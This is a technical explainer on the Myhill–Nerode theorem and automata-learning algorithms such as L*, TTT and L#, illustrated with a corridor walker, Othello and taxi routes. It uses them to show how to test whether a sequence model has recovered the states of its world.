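# Myhill–Nerode tests and automata learning for checking whether a model has recovered the state of its world

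## When two histories lead to the same state

The Myhill–Nerode theorem dates from the late 1950s and belongs to automata theory, the study of machines with a fixed, finite memory. It states that two sequences of events leave a system in the same state exactly when the same continuations can follow both. Researchers now use the theorem to test neural networks that learn from sequences alone. Such a network may be trained on the move lists of many board games but no boards, or on the turns of taxi rides but no maps. The next move it predicts is usually legal, but the training data can't show whether it has recovered the board or only learned which symbols tend to follow which. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to investigate this through the network's behavior. If two states of the world allow different continuations,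 some sequence can follow one but not the other, and a tester can try that sequence on the network.

### A corridor with five rooms

A corridor has five rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A walker starts in room 3 and moves one room at a time, either left (L) or right (R). Room 1 has no door on its left and room 5 has none on its right, so L is invalid in room 1 and R is invalid in room 5. An observer outside the corridor is given only a string of moves, such as LRRL, and told whether the walk was valid.

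A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is the standard description of such a system. It has

- a finite set of states, one of which is the start state,
- a finite alphabet of symbols,
- a rule that fixes exactly one next state for each state and symbol,
- a set of accepting states.

The corridor's automaton has six states: the five rooms and a reject state for a walker who has tried to go through a wall. Every move from the reject state leads back to it. Only the rooms are accepting states. The automaton accepts a sequence if it ends in an accepting state after reading the sequence symbol by symbol from the start state. Its language is the set of all sequences it accepts. LL and LRRL are in the corridor's language, but LLL is not. A language is regular if some DFA accepts it.

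In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Rabin and Scott described an automaton as a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types a sequence and presses an "end of question" button, and a light shows yes or no. The states are hidden inside the box, so the person can learn about them only by typing sequences and watching the light.

The sequence typed so far is the history (or prefix), and a sequence that may come after it is a continuation (or suffix). A first idea is to compare next moves. That separates room 1 from room 5, but in rooms 2, 3 and 4 both moves are valid, and anyone who checks only the next move will take the three for one room. Two moves are enough to tell them apart. From room 3 a walker can go left twice; from room 2 the second L runs into the wall. LL is therefore a distinguishing suffix for the two rooms, a continuation valid after one history and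 invalid after another. (What Vafa and colleagues call the Myhill–Nerode boundary of two states consists of the distinguishing suffixes that have no shorter distinguishing suffix as their beginning. They can differ in length: LRLL belongs to the boundary of rooms 3 and 2 as much as LL does.)

The table below has one history for each state of the corridor, with the validity of four continuations after it.

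| History | Ends in | L | R | LL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | room 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| L | room 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (empty) | room 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| R | room 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RR | room 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| LLL | reject state | no | no | no | no |

No two rows are alike, even without the second column, so a reader who knows nothing about the rooms can tell that these six histories lead to six different states.

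### The theorem and its proof

Write K for a language, since L already stands for a move. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the joined sequences uw and vw are either both in K or both outside it:

u ~ v  if and only if, for all w,  uw ∈ K ⇔ vw ∈ K.

This is the Nerode relation, and a Nerode class is the set of all histories equivalent to a given one. The definition uses only sequences and their validity, so it applies even to a system whose internals can't be inspected. In the corridor, the empty history, LR, RL and LRRL belong to one class because each leaves the walker in room 3. LLLRRR also has as many Ls as Rs, but its third L is invalid, so it belongs to a different class, with LLL and every other history that contains an invalid move. No continuation of these histories is valid.

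By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many Nerode classes, and the smallest DFA for a regular language has one state for each class. *Notes on State Minimization* (Trevisan and Williams, 2017) proves this in two short steps.

**A DFA that accepts K needs at least one state per class.** Suppose the histories u and v both bring the DFA to the state q. For any continuation w, it reads the same symbols from q and ends in the same state, so it accepts both uw and vw or rejects both. Then u and v are equivalent. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different states, so a language with infinitely many classes has no DFA.

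If K has finitely many classes, an automaton with one state per class is enough to recognize K. The state [u] is the class that contains the history u. The start state is the class of the empty history. From [u], the symbol a leads to [ua]. The state [u] is accepting if u is in K.

This recipe uses one member u to represent the whole class, and the result is the same whichever member is chosen. If u ~ v, then ua ~ va, because following ua with w is the same as following u with aw, and u and v agree on every continuation, including aw. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) calls the relation a "right congruence" because of this property. A class also cannot contain both valid and invalid histories, since the empty continuation would separate them. The automaton therefore goes from the start state to [u] as it reads u, and it accepts u exactly when u is in K.

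The result is the minimal automaton, which is unique up to the names of its states. Each state of any other DFA of the same size for K can be matched with the class of the histories that reach it. This match is one to one because there are as many states as classes, and the transitions agree.

Trevisan and Williams draw a practical rule from the first step: to show that a language needs at least k states, it is enough to find k histories and a distinguishing suffix for every pair. The table above does this for six histories, so the corridor needs at least six states. The rule also works when states don't correspond to places. For the language of strings of 0s and 1s with a 1 in the second-to-last position, the histories 00, 01, 10 and 11 are all distinguishable from one another. A DFA for this language needs four states because it has to keep track of the last two symbols, the only part of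 the history that affects which continuations it should accept.

The language of strings with some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s (01, 0011, 000111 and so on) has infinitely many classes. Among the histories 0, 00, 000 and so on, a run of k 1s completes only the history of k 0s, so each history is in a different class. Henzinger (2003), in *Myhill-Nerode Theorem*, sorts the histories of this language by how many 1s they still lack. This also gives infinitely many classes but is slightly too coarse. It groups the empty history with 01 because both lack none, yet appending 01 to the empty history gives a string in the language, while appending it to 01 does not. A corridor with no right-hand end has infinitely many classes too. If its rooms are numbered from the left end, going left k times is possible from every room beyond room k but not from room k itself, so each room is its own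 class.

### Myhill's relation and Nerode's

The theorem is usually credited to a 1957 technical report by John Myhill and to Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). Rabin and Scott present two different relations, one named after each of them. Under Nerode's relation, two sequences x and y are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. Under Myhill's, x and y are equivalent if zxw and zyw are both valid or both invalid for every z that comes before and every w that comes after.

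In the corridor, LR and the empty sequence are equivalent in Nerode's sense, since both leave the walker in room 3. They are not equivalent in Myhill's sense, because a walker who has first gone LL to room 1 cannot then do LR. Myhill's classes record what a string of moves does from every possible room. This depends on how far the string goes to the left, how far it goes to the right, and where it ends relative to its start. Five rooms allow 55 combinations of these, and strings that hit a wall from every room form one more class, so the corridor has 56 Myhill classes and six Nerode classes. Rabin and Scott give r to the power r as the upper limit on the number of Myhill classes for an automaton with r states. They turn to Nerode's relation because it leads to the machine with the fewest states, and it is also the relation to use for deciding whether two histories lead to the same state.

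Myhill's relation is still useful for grading how hard a world is to track. Its classes form a monoid, meaning that any two can be combined to give a class, just as two strings can be joined to give a string. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels by the type of monoid behind them. The corridor is on the second-easiest level, "aperiodic", because repeating any string of moves soon stops changing where the walker ends up, which is either the same room each time or against a wall. Several commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier levels of the benchmark. On the two harder levels, their scores fell as the sequences grew longer, to near zero on the hardest problems. The top level includes tasks such as tracking variables that keep swapping values. The Myhill–Nerode theorem covers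 all these worlds because they have finitely many states, but having finitely many states doesn't guarantee that a network will track them.

### Finding the classes by splitting

The definition of equivalence ranges over infinitely many continuations, but someone who already has an automaton can use a shortcut, Moore's algorithm. *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a stepwise refinement of a partition. The algorithm starts with a coarse grouping of the states and splits the groups until no group splits further.

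In round 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rest. After round h, two states share a group if they agree on all continuations of length h or less. Each new round uses only the previous groups and the table of moves. Two states stay together if they were together before and each symbol takes them to states that were together before. This works because a continuation of length h + 1 is one symbol followed by a continuation of length h.

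For the corridor the rounds go like this:

| Round | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {reject} |
| 1 | {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5}, {reject} |
| 2 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {reject} |
| 3 | no change |

In round 1, room 1 separates from the large group because L leads from it to the reject state, and room 5 separates because R does. Rooms 2, 3 and 4 stay together as the middle group. In round 2, room 2 separates because L takes it to room 1, which is now in its own group, while L takes rooms 3 and 4 to rooms in the middle group. R separates room 4 from room 3 in the same way. Round 3 changes nothing, and because each round depends only on the previous grouping, the algorithm can stop. All six states remain distinct, as expected, because the automaton was already minimal.

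If we add a lamp to the corridor that switches on or off every time the walker enters room 1, a faithful description has eleven states: one for each room with the lamp on, one for each room with the lamp off, and the reject state. Moore's algorithm never separates "room 4, lamp on" from "room 4, lamp off", because the lamp has no effect on any move. No string of moves can therefore show whether the lamp is on, even though it is a real feature of the world. Merging the states that the algorithm leaves together gives what Berstel and colleagues call the quotient automaton, which accepts the same language. Here that is the original corridor automaton with six states.

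The number of rounds is the length of continuation needed to tell all the states apart, so it matters to anyone testing a black box. Each round before the last has to split at least one group of states, so an automaton with n states takes at most n − 2 rounds. A ticket for ten rides reaches that limit. It has twelve states, one for each number of rides left from ten down to none, plus the reject state, and a ticket with ten rides left behaves like one with nine until somebody attempts the tenth ride. Most automata need far fewer rounds. Berstel and colleagues report results showing that only a few random automata need more than about log n. But the worlds that interest people are not random. In a corridor of 1,001 rooms, rooms 500 and 501 cannot be told apart by any continuation of up to 499 moves, although log n is only about 10.

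When the automaton is known, finding which of its states are equivalent takes little computation. For an automaton with n states, Moore's method takes quadratic time at worst, and John Hopcroft's algorithm takes time proportional to n log n.

### Games and street maps as automata

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a history of tokens, as the symbols are called in this setting, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. In next-token training, developers run the network over a large stock of recorded sequences and adjust its weights at each position so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. No label for the underlying state enters into this. (A probabilistic relative of the Nerode relation compares the probabilities of continuations; the relation as Nerode framed it asks only whether they are valid.)

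Vafa and colleagues model the world behind the sequences as a DFA, as in the corridor example. It has one reject state that cannot be left, and every other state accepts. In the board game Othello, a state is a position together with the player whose turn it is, and an illegal move leads to the reject state. Different openings can lead to the same state, and from there the same continuations are legal.

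Vafa and colleagues' street map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each with a compass direction. At most one street leaves an intersection in any direction, so the current intersection and the direction taken determine the next intersection. A ride is a sequence made up of an origin, a destination, a series of directions and an end token. Because the end token is valid only at the destination, two taxis at the same intersection with different destinations are in different states. Some continuation completes the ride for one and is an error for the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore count one state for every pair of current intersection and destination, plus one for a finished ride, which makes 20,976,401. The origin isn't part of the state because, once the taxi has reached an intersection, where it started doesn't affect which continuations are valid. Where a turn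 is legal only for cars arriving from one side, the map has two nodes for the same physical corner.

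## What agreement on every sequence would establish

Suppose that after any valid history, a model accepts a continuation exactly when its world allows it. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each token in turn a probability above some small threshold. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world as this complete, trace-level agreement. Nobody could check it for any but very small worlds, but partial agreement can't settle any question that complete agreement leaves open.

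Vafa and colleagues prove that the definition, which covers sequences of any length, is equivalent to getting every next token right after every valid history. Agreement on every sequence implies next-token agreement because a single token is a continuation of length one. The converse follows from reading a continuation token by token. If the continuation is valid, all its beginnings are valid too, since nothing leads out of the reject state, so the model accepts each token. If it is invalid, some token is the first to make it so. The history before that token is valid, so the model rejects the token and with it the whole continuation. The proof requires the model to be right after every valid history, and a model that is right after nearly all of them can still be far from agreement on longer sequences.

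If the model and the world have the same language, they have the same Nerode classes and therefore the same minimal automaton. A model that agrees with the five-room corridor on every sequence has six classes, one for each room and one for the reject state, and L and R connect the classes just as they connect those six states. The classes aren't labeled, but we can identify room 4 as the class reached by a single R from the start, which allows one more R but not two.

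### Traces and bisimulation

Agreement on whole sequences may look weaker than agreement at each step. Process theory, the study of systems that act and interact in steps, has a name for each kind of agreement. *A Short Introduction to Process Theory* (Middelburg, 2016) uses transition systems, which consist of states, labelled actions that lead from state to state, and an initial state. The corridor without its reject state is a transition system. A trace is a sequence of actions that a system can perform from its initial state, so the corridor's traces are the valid walks. Two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same traces.

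A bisimulation between two systems T and T′ is a relation between their states that meets three conditions:

- It relates the two initial states.
- If it relates s to s′, and T can go from s to t by an action a, then T′ can go from s′ by a to some t′ that it relates to t.
- The same holds with T and T′ exchanged.

Middelburg illustrates this with a merge connection, a network device with two input ports and one output port. One design stores each datum together with the port it came in through, and another stores only the datum. A bisimulation relates the first design's two states for a datum to the second design's single state, because the input port does not affect what can happen next.

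Bisimilar systems always have the same traces, since each step in one system has a matching step in the other. The converse holds if both systems are deterministic, meaning that a sequence of actions from the start leads to at most one state. The proof relates two reachable states s and s′ whenever tr(s) = tr(s′), where tr(s) is the set of action sequences possible from s.

1. The relation holds between the initial states, because the systems are trace equivalent.
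2. Let s and s′ be related, and let a lead from s to t. Then a is in tr(s), so it is in tr(s′) as well, and a leads from s′ to some state t′.
3. By determinism, a leads from s only to t. A sequence w is therefore possible from t exactly when aw is possible from s. The same goes for t′ and s′.
4. Since tr(s) = tr(s′), it follows that tr(t) = tr(t′), so t and t′ are related. The argument works equally well in the other direction.

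*The SL synchronous language, revisited* uses the same relation to prove the result for programs in one language and calls it "an expected property of deterministic systems".

Middelburg also describes systems as bisimilar when no experiment can tell them apart if the experimenter sees only which actions occur at each stage. In a deterministic world such as Othello, agreement on sequences is therefore the most that any outside test could establish about which moves are possible. The sequence model also counts as deterministic, even when its developers sample its output at random, because the history fixes the probabilities of the next token and the sampled token then becomes part of the history.

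### When one history can lead to two states

Middelburg gives the example of a split connection, a branching system that takes in a datum at one port and sends it out at either of two others, l and m. In the first version, the device chooses the exit after the datum has arrived. In the second, it chooses at the moment of arrival, and so enters either a state that allows only l or a state that allows only m. The two versions have the same traces, but no bisimulation relates them. A bisimulation would have to relate the first version's state after arrival, which allows both exits, to a state of the second version that allows only one.

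Other notions of equivalence lie between the two. *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I* compares the ones in the literature and finds fifteen distinct ones for a broad class of processes.

A model trained on logs of the second device could agree with them on every sequence. After each arrival it would accept both exits, and both occur in the logs. But each time, one exit is already closed, so a user who plans on m will fail whenever the device has settled on l. The model has recovered the set of states the device might be in, which is all that can be learned from the logs.

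Whether a world branches also depends on what the log records. If the corridor's log recorded every move as "step", a step from room 3 could lead to room 2 or room 4. Every sequence of steps would be possible, so the language would have a single class, and a model that accepts every sequence would agree with the corridor on all of them.

### World states that share a class

Even in a deterministic world, a Nerode class can contain several world states. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. A finished board allows no further move, so only the empty continuation is valid after it. All finished boards are therefore in one class, whether Black won 50–14 or lost 31–33. Two unfinished boards are also equivalent if the only move left in each is to the same square, however much their other discs differ. Vafa and colleagues treat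 each position as a separate state, so some pairs of their states have no distinguishing suffix.

Like the lamp, the color of the corridor's walls doesn't affect the sequences, so a model that agrees with a red corridor on every sequence also agrees with a blue one. Similarly, the street map of Manhattan that Vafa and colleagues use has a length for every street, but doubling all the lengths wouldn't change which turns are legal.

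Longer or better-chosen sequences of the same symbols can't distinguish the two cases, because the world's outputs are the same in both, but adding a new symbol can.

### What a new token makes visible

We can add a token B, for "bright", to the corridor whose lamp switches whenever the walker enters room 1. B is valid only in room 5 while the lamp is on, and it changes neither the room nor the lamp. Room 5 then splits into two classes, because B is valid with the lamp on and invalid with it off. Room 4 splits in the same way on RB, and room 1 on RRRRB, since going right never takes the walker into room 1 and so leaves the lamp unchanged. Although B is valid in only one room, all five rooms split into two classes, and the minimal automaton has all eleven states of the faithful description.

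Suppose Othello's vocabulary gains three tokens, "Black wins", "White wins" and "draw", each valid only after a finished game with that result. The single class of finished boards then splits into four, one for each result and one for games whose result is already written down. Two previously equivalent positions with one move left now fall into different classes if that move leads to different results. This can in turn separate positions with two moves left, and so on backwards, much like the rounds of Moore's algorithm. Wins for Black by different margins stay in the same class, but tokens for the final score would separate them.

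Removing a token has the opposite effect. In the taxi data, the destination matters only because the end token is valid there and nowhere else. Without that token, the number of classes for rides under way would fall from nearly 21 million to at most 4,580, one per intersection, even though the destination would still appear at the start of every ride. A claim that a model has recovered the state of its world is therefore incomplete unless the vocabulary is specified.

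### States that no history reaches

Agreement covers only the states reachable from the start. In Othello, the four central squares are occupied from the beginning and discs never leave the board, so no game reaches a position with an empty center. A person who knows the rules could still work out which moves would be legal there, but a model whose only input is a list of moves from the standard opening can't be given such a position. Developers could close this gap with different sequences, such as games that begin with tokens describing an arbitrary position.

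Agreement also leaves open what the model does after an invalid history, since Vafa and colleagues' definition compares continuations only after valid histories. After an invalid one, a network can't reject every continuation as a reject state does, because its next-token probabilities always sum to one. A model that agrees perfectly on valid play may continue after an illegal move as if nothing had happened, or it may produce nonsense.

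### The least a system must remember

Nerode classes also determine the least a system must remember to judge every move correctly. Heng (2026) proves this in *Global Coherence*, a paper on what a program must track to supervise several AI agents. A summary of the world state is *exact* if any two states with the same summary allow the same actions. It is *self-updating* if taking the same action in any two states with the same summary leads to states that also share a summary, so the program can update the summary without looking at the world again.

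In the corridor, the summary "left end, middle or right end" is exact, since the three cases allow different moves and all rooms within a case allow the same ones. But it isn't self-updating, because after an L from the middle, the walker may be in room 1 or still in the middle, and the old summary doesn't determine which.

Heng calls two states x and x′ equivalent, written x ≈ x′, if they allow the same actions after every sequence of actions, including the empty one. This is the coarsest grouping that is both exact and self-updating. If any other exact and self-updating summary gives two states the same value, they still share a value after any sequence of actions, because the summary is self-updating. They then allow the same actions, because it is exact, so they are equivalent under ≈. The classical counterpart is the Nerode equivalence, which Berstel and colleagues describe as the coarsest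 grouping of an automaton's states that respects the transitions and never mixes accepting states with rejecting ones.

The theorem requires each action to lead from a given state to just one next state, which rules out worlds like the second split connection. Matching ≈ with the Nerode classes also requires a fixed start state, a dead state that absorbs every invalid action, and a comparison restricted to valid histories and the states they reach. The corridor, Othello and the taxi rides meet these conditions.

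When a world can end, ≈ can merge its final state with the dead state. A used-up ten-ride ticket allows no further action, and neither does the dead state, so ≈ groups them. But ten rides form a valid history and eleven don't, so the empty continuation separates those histories in the Nerode sense. The ticket's minimal automaton has twelve states, while ≈ produces eleven groups. Heng's further statement that these groups form the minimal monitor can thus be off by one state, although the equivalence he proves for valid histories still holds.

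### The same answers from different workings

The theorem applies directly to a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. If two histories leave it with the same memory, it will give the same answers on every continuation. A recurrent network that agrees perfectly with its world must therefore have different memories for histories from different Nerode classes. It may also make distinctions that don't matter, as the merge connection does when it stores the port of entry.

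A transformer, the kind of network that Vafa and colleagues trained, has the whole history available at every step, so it can work out each answer afresh without keeping a self-updating summary. To recognize strings with a 1 in the second-to-last position, it can look up that symbol, and nothing in it has to correspond to the four states of the minimal automaton. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that transformers with few layers can represent any finite automaton, so perfect agreement doesn't imply that a network steps through the states one by one.

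Even a system that stores the state may store it in an unexpected form. One of Heng's examples is a task with a spending limit and several obligations to complete before finishing. With 20 units to spend and three obligations, the minimal automaton has (20 + 1) × 2³ + 2 = 170 states. A program can hold the same information as a number from 0 to 20, three yes-or-no marks and a record of whether the task has ended.

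Adding tokens can extend the language to cover the winner or the lamp, and adding starting positions can extend it to boards that no ordinary game reaches. But if two networks give the same answers to every sequence, no test on sequences can show that they reach those answers by different means. Evidence about how a network arrives at its answers has to come from its activations.

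## Learning an automaton by asking questions

Moore's algorithm finds the Nerode classes of a world whose automaton is already known. A tester working with a black box has only sequences and the verdicts on them. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), Dana Angluin showed that a program can work out the minimal automaton from such verdicts if someone also tells it when its guess is wrong. Her algorithm, L*, approximates the Nerode relation with a growing list of distinguishing suffixes, and most later algorithms are variations on it.

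### Two kinds of question

A learner knows the alphabet of a regular language K and nothing else about it. A teacher knows K and answers two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether a given sequence is in K.
- An equivalence query asks whether a given automaton accepts exactly K. If it doesn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton gets wrong.

Membership queries alone can't confirm that the learner's automaton is correct. However many walks the learner has tried, a corridor with a wall further along could have given the same answers. An equivalence query can confirm it, but these queries are hard to answer for a real system, so testers usually replace them with a large set of test sequences, which can miss an error. For now, we assume the teacher never misses an error.

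The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Its rows are histories, its columns are suffixes from a set E, and an entry is 1 if the history followed by the suffix is in K and 0 otherwise. The upper part holds a set S of histories, the candidates for states. The lower part holds the histories in S extended by one symbol, except those already in S. At the start, both S and E contain only the empty sequence.

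Write row(u) for the entries in the row of u. Two histories have equal rows if they agree on every suffix in E:

u ~E v  if and only if, for all e in E,  ue ∈ K ⇔ ve ∈ K.

This is the Nerode relation with a finite set of suffixes, E, in place of all continuations. Histories with different rows are always in different classes, but histories with equal rows can still be in different classes if E doesn't yet contain a suffix that separates them.

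Before the learner can build an automaton, the table has to meet two conditions, which *Learning Automata* (2024), a tutorial on L*, gives together with their repairs:

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If row(sa) doesn't, the learner moves sa into S.
- It is consistent if any two histories s and t in S with equal rows still have equal rows after each symbol a. If row(sa) and row(ta) differ in the column e, the learner adds the suffix ae to E.

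The full Nerode relation is closed and consistent, so its classes can serve as the states of the minimal automaton. When a table is closed and consistent, the learner can likewise use the distinct rows of its upper part as states. The symbol a leads from row(s) to row(sa). This row appears in the upper part because the table is closed, and it doesn't depend on which history s represents the current state because the table is consistent. The start state is the row of the empty history, and a state accepts if its row has a 1 under the empty suffix.

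### A run on three rooms

In a three-room corridor where a walker starts in room 1, there are four Nerode classes, one for each room and one for the reject state. But the learner knows only that the symbols are L and R.

The learner's first membership queries show that the empty history and R are valid but L isn't. The row of L doesn't occur in the upper part of the table, so the learner moves L up and asks about LL and LR, which are both invalid. The table is now closed, and it is consistent because no two rows in the upper part are equal.

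| Part | History | (empty) |
|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | 1 |
| upper | L | 0 |
| lower | R | 1 |
| lower | LL | 0 |
| lower | LR | 0 |

The first hypothesis has two states. R leads from the accepting state back to itself, and L leads to a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves, so it accepts only strings of Rs, of any length. The teacher returns the counterexample RL, which the hypothesis rejects even though the walker can go to room 2 and back.

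The learner adds RL and its prefix R to S. The empty history and R both have a 1 under the only suffix in E so far. But L is invalid after the empty history and valid after R, so the table is inconsistent, and the learner adds L to E.

| Part | History | (empty) | L | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | 1 | 0 | A |
| upper | L | 0 | 0 | reject |
| upper | R | 1 | 1 | B |
| upper | RL | 1 | 0 | A |
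| lower | LL | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | LR | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | RR | 1 | 1 | B |
| lower | RLL | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | RLR | 1 | 1 | B |

The second hypothesis has three states. A is room 1, but B covers both room 2 and room 3, since a walker can go left from either. R leads from B back to B, so the automaton lets the walker go right forever, as if the corridor had no far end. (It doesn't keep count of the rooms, though: one step to the left from B always leads to room 1, however far the walker has gone.)

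The teacher returns RRR, which runs into the wall, and the learner adds RR and RRR to S. R and RR have equal rows, but one more R is valid after the first and invalid after the second. The learner therefore adds the suffix R to E. (It could also have added LL, which separates the same two histories.)

| Part | History | (empty) | L | R | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | 1 | 0 | 1 | room 1 |
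| upper | L | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| upper | R | 1 | 1 | 1 | room 2 |
| upper | RL | 1 | 0 | 1 | room 1 |
| upper | RR | 1 | 1 | 0 | room 3 |
| upper | RRR | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | LL | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | LR | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | RLL | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| lower | RLR | 1 | 1 | 1 | room 2 |
| lower | RRL | 1 | 1 | 1 | room 2 |
| lower | RRRL | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
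| lower | RRRR | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |

This table is closed and consistent and has four different rows. The third equivalence query confirms the automaton. We added the names in the last column, since the learner's output is just four states and the moves between them, with nothing to identify the states as rooms. The table has 39 entries, but many repeat a sequence (RR followed by L is the same as RRL followed by nothing), so the learner needed answers for only 27 sequences.

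### Why the questions come to an end

Each counterexample adds at least one distinct row to the table. Suppose the learner has added a counterexample z and all its beginnings to S, but no new row has appeared and the table is still consistent. When the refuted automaton reads z, it starts in the row of the empty history. If it is in row(p) after reading a beginning p of z, the next symbol a takes it to row(sa), where s is an older history with the same row as p. By consistency, row(sa) equals row(pa). Repeating this for each symbol shows that the automaton ends in row(z), whose entry under the empty suffix is the correct classification of z. This contradicts the fact that the automaton gets z wrong. So either a new row appeared or the table became inconsistent, in which case the repair splits two rows that were equal.

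Strings with different rows belong to different Nerode classes, so a language with n classes has at most n different rows. The first hypothesis has at least one state, so the teacher can refute at most n − 1 hypotheses. The automaton the teacher accepts recognizes K and has at most n states, so it is the minimal one.

The size of the table limits the number of membership queries. Let k be the number of symbols in the alphabet and m the length of the longest counterexample. E has at most n suffixes, because each new suffix splits a row. S has at most n + m(n − 1) histories: one at the start, at most n − 1 from repairs to closedness, and at most m from each of at most n − 1 counterexamples. With k extensions for each history, the table has at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n entries, which grows like kmn². For the three-room corridor the limit is 3 × 13 × 4 = 156 queries, four times as many as the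 run needed.

### Getting more out of a counterexample

L* puts every beginning of a counterexample into the table. The counterexample RRR is short, but a teacher that searches with long random walks might return one with a thousand moves, of which perhaps only one matters. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a way to locate that move. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) states the observation behind their method, that any counterexample can be split into a beginning u, a symbol a and a suffix v such that the hypothesis goes wrong at a and v exposes the error.

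The method keeps one representative history for each state of the hypothesis. The learner replaces the first i symbols of the counterexample with the representative of the state they lead to, keeps the rest, and asks for the verdict on the result. The answer is the correct verdict on the counterexample when i = 0 and the hypothesis's wrong verdict when all the symbols have been replaced, so it must change somewhere in between.

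In the corridor, the second hypothesis has the empty string as the representative for A, R for B and L for the reject state. Replacing the first 0, 1, 2 and 3 symbols of RRR with the representative of the state they reach gives RRR, RRR, RR and R, with verdicts 0, 0, 1 and 1. The verdict changes at the second R. The hypothesis sends both R and RR to B, but the suffix R is valid after R and invalid after RR. This suffix therefore belongs in E, and the other prefixes of the counterexample don't have to go into S.

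Because the first and last answers differ, the learner can find a change by binary search, asking about the middle and continuing with the half whose ends still differ. A counterexample of a thousand moves takes about ten queries. The method then adds a single suffix to E, whereas an alternative by Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli adds all suffixes of the counterexample, as *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) describes. With one representative for each state, no two histories in S have equal rows, so consistency never fails. The number of membership queries falls from order kmn² to order kn² + n log m. Longer counterexamples now add few queries, but they can make the queries longer, because the suffix v can be almost as long as the counterexample.

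### Trees instead of tables

A table has an entry for every history under every suffix, even when the first entry already settles the matter. A history that is invalid in the corridor is in the reject state, and asking what can follow it is a waste of queries. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree. Its inner nodes are suffixes and its leaves are states. To place a history, the learner asks about the suffix at the top and follows the branch for the answer until it arrives at a leaf. For the corridor, the tree can ask these questions in order:

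1. Is the history itself valid? If not, it leads to the reject state.
2. Is L valid after it? If not, it leads to room 1.
3. Is R valid after it? If not, it leads to room 3, and otherwise to room 2.

The four representatives (empty), L, R and RR and their one-symbol extensions make nine histories. A table with three suffixes has 27 entries for them, while the tree places all nine with 17 answers. When a counterexample shows that a leaf wrongly combines two classes, the learner replaces that leaf with a node for the new suffix v and two leaves below it. The worst case is no better than with a table, because a tree can be as lopsided as this one, with n − 1 questions on its longest branch.

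A long v is a bigger problem in a tree, since the learner repeats it for every history that passes the node. In *The TTT Algorithm*, Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014) treat v as temporary and replace it with shorter suffixes. The final set is suffix-closed, meaning that removing the first symbol of any suffix in the set leaves a string that is also in the set. A tree with n leaves has at most n − 1 inner nodes, so no suffix in such a set can be longer than n − 2 symbols, however long the counterexamples were. The number of rounds in Moore's algorithm has the same limit. According to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), TTT is widely considered the state of the art and provably uses as little memory as possible. The developers of the software library LearnLib have since built two algorithms on the same idea, Lλ and TTTλ, described in *Learnlib 10 Years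 Later* (2025).

### Proving that states differ

In L*, rows that are equal may turn out to differ when the next suffix is added, but rows that differ will always differ. L# ("L-sharp"), the algorithm that Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021) presented in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, relies only on differences. It keeps every sequence it has tried in a tree, with one node for each history. Two nodes are apart if the learner has tried the same continuation, called the witness, after both and got different results. A missing result is not evidence that two nodes are the same or different.

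Vaandrager and colleagues write L# for machines that give an output after every symbol, so we can imagine that the corridor reports "open" or "wall" at each move. The algorithm maintains a basis, a set of nodes that are all apart from each other and so must be different states. The nodes one symbol beyond the basis form the frontier. Four rules apply in any order:

1. If a frontier node is apart from every node in the basis, it is a new state and joins the basis.
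2. If the learner hasn't yet tried some symbol after a basis node, it tries it.
3. If a frontier node could still be either of two basis nodes, the learner tries the witness for those two after it. They gave different results, so the frontier node has to differ from at least one of them.
4. If no frontier node is a new state and every symbol has been tried in the basis, the learner may match each frontier node with a basis node it isn't apart from, and ask an equivalence query.

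Suppose the basis contains the start (room 1) and R (room 2), with L as the witness. RR is on the frontier, so the learner tries RRL under rule 3. The last L is open, so RR is apart from the start, and the hypothesis treats RR as the same state as R. The counterexample RRR later shows that an R is open after R but not after RR. RR is then apart from both basis nodes, so the learner adds it to the basis by rule 1.

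The algorithm ends because every step except the last raises a score. For a basis of s nodes, the score is s(s + 1)/2, plus the number of symbols tried after each basis node, summed over the basis, plus the number of pairs of a basis node and a frontier node known to be apart. The first term has to be quadratic because moving a frontier node into the basis can remove up to s pairs from the third term. The first term then grows by s + 1, so the score still rises by at least 1. For a machine with n states and k symbols, the score can't exceed n(n + 1)/2 + kn + (n − 1)(kn + 1), which is 45 for the three-room corridor.

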